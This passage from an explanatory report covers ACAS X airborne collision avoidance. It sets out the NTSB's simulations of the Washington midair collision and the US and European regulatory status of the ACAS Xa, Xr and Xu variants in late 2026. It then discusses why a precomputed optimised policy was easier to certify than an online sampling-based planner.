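ACAS Xa has the same limit, so it wouldn't have given a resolution advisory either. *Midair Collision Involving US Army PAT25 and PSA Airlines Flight 5342* (Wagner, 2026) presents the NTSB's simulations of the accident. With ACAS Xa, the traffic advisory came eight seconds earlier. ACAS Xa with the limit lowered to 300 feet reduced the risk of a near collision by more than 90 per cent. In another simulation, the airliner kept its TCAS and the helicopter carried a trial version of ACAS Xr, the variant for helicopters. This reduced the risk by more than half.

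The optimised table thus mattered less in this accident than a rule that overrides it. An online planner with the same rule would also have been silent. The NTSB recommended that the FAA study whether a lower limit is safe, because the original concern about unnecessary alerts near the ground may still be partly justified.

### Where the variants stand in late 2026

The committees finished the ACAS Xa standard in 2018, and the FAA's order for manufacturers took effect in February 2020. An FAA presentation lists no certifications under that order. The NTSB's report contradicts Bianco's claim in *ACAS X Is Already in the Cockpit* that commercial aircraft have used the system for years.

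The delay is partly because Boeing and Airbus didn't want to install a system they couldn't certify in Europe, where the law did not accept ACAS Xa as an alternative to TCAS until 10 March 2025, as FlightGlobal reported. Airlines also don't have to switch. The FAA stopped accepting new TCAS designs in March 2022, but manufacturers can keep producing existing designs.

That may change because of the Washington accident. The NTSB recommended that the FAA require ACAS X on new aircraft and on existing ones that must carry TCAS. In April 2026 the House of Representatives passed the ALERT Act, which would start the process of making ACAS Xa mandatory for these aircraft. The bill allows up to four years from the first committee meeting to the final rule, according to the House Armed Services Committee's summary, *H.R. 7613, the Airspace Location and Enhanced Risk Transparency Act of 2026* (2026).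 Airlines would then need time to install the equipment.

On 7 December 2026, House and Senate leaders agreed on a joint bill. It directs the FAA to draw up a plan for advancing ACAS X, according to *Congress Reaches Deal On ROTOR Act, Expanding ADS-B In Requirements* (Walsh, 2026). Both chambers still have to vote on the bill.

The helicopter version is at an earlier stage. It is needed partly because TCAS has blind spots directly above and below the aircraft, which Rorie (2023) describes as a severe limitation for helicopters. *Detect and Avoid and Collision Avoidance Flight Test Results with ACAS Xr* (Rorie and Smith, 2024) reports on a series of flight tests that NASA finished in October 2023. EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-354* (2026) invited comments on a draft standard until 4 May 2026.

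ACAS Xu, for unmanned aircraft, also advises turns, because many of these aircraft can't climb or descend as fast as an airliner. ACAS Xu already has a published standard. Unmanned Airspace, a trade publication, reports that FAA equipment orders in effect since February 2026 include a class of radar intended to support it.

### How far the case carries over to other machines

ACAS X shows that regulators will accept a policy optimised by computer rather than written by hand, and that they don't insist on a complete proof or on computing everything in advance. The system computes the tracking, weighting and extra penalties in flight, and these went through the same approval process as the table.

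An online sampling-based planner would still be harder to approve, because it can choose different actions in identical situations and its developers would have to guarantee its decision time. They could use the same encounter models and stress tests, but they would have to run the whole search at every step of every simulated encounter. At a tenth of a second per decision and 40 decisions per encounter, a billion encounters would take about 127 years of processor time.

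Collision avoidance is also unusually well suited to a table. Encounters are short, and five variables are enough to describe the most important features of each one. The system doesn't have to take special actions to locate the intruder, and developers had months of radar data on how aircraft behave. A robot that searches a building for hours has none of these advantages.

ACAS X doesn't show that precomputed policies are safer in practice than online planners. Researchers tested the online planners described in earlier sections in simulations and on a few test robots, so there is no accident rate for them from everyday operation, and there isn't one yet for ACAS Xa either. TCAS does have a long service record, but better radar, procedures and training also contributed to the fall in collisions.
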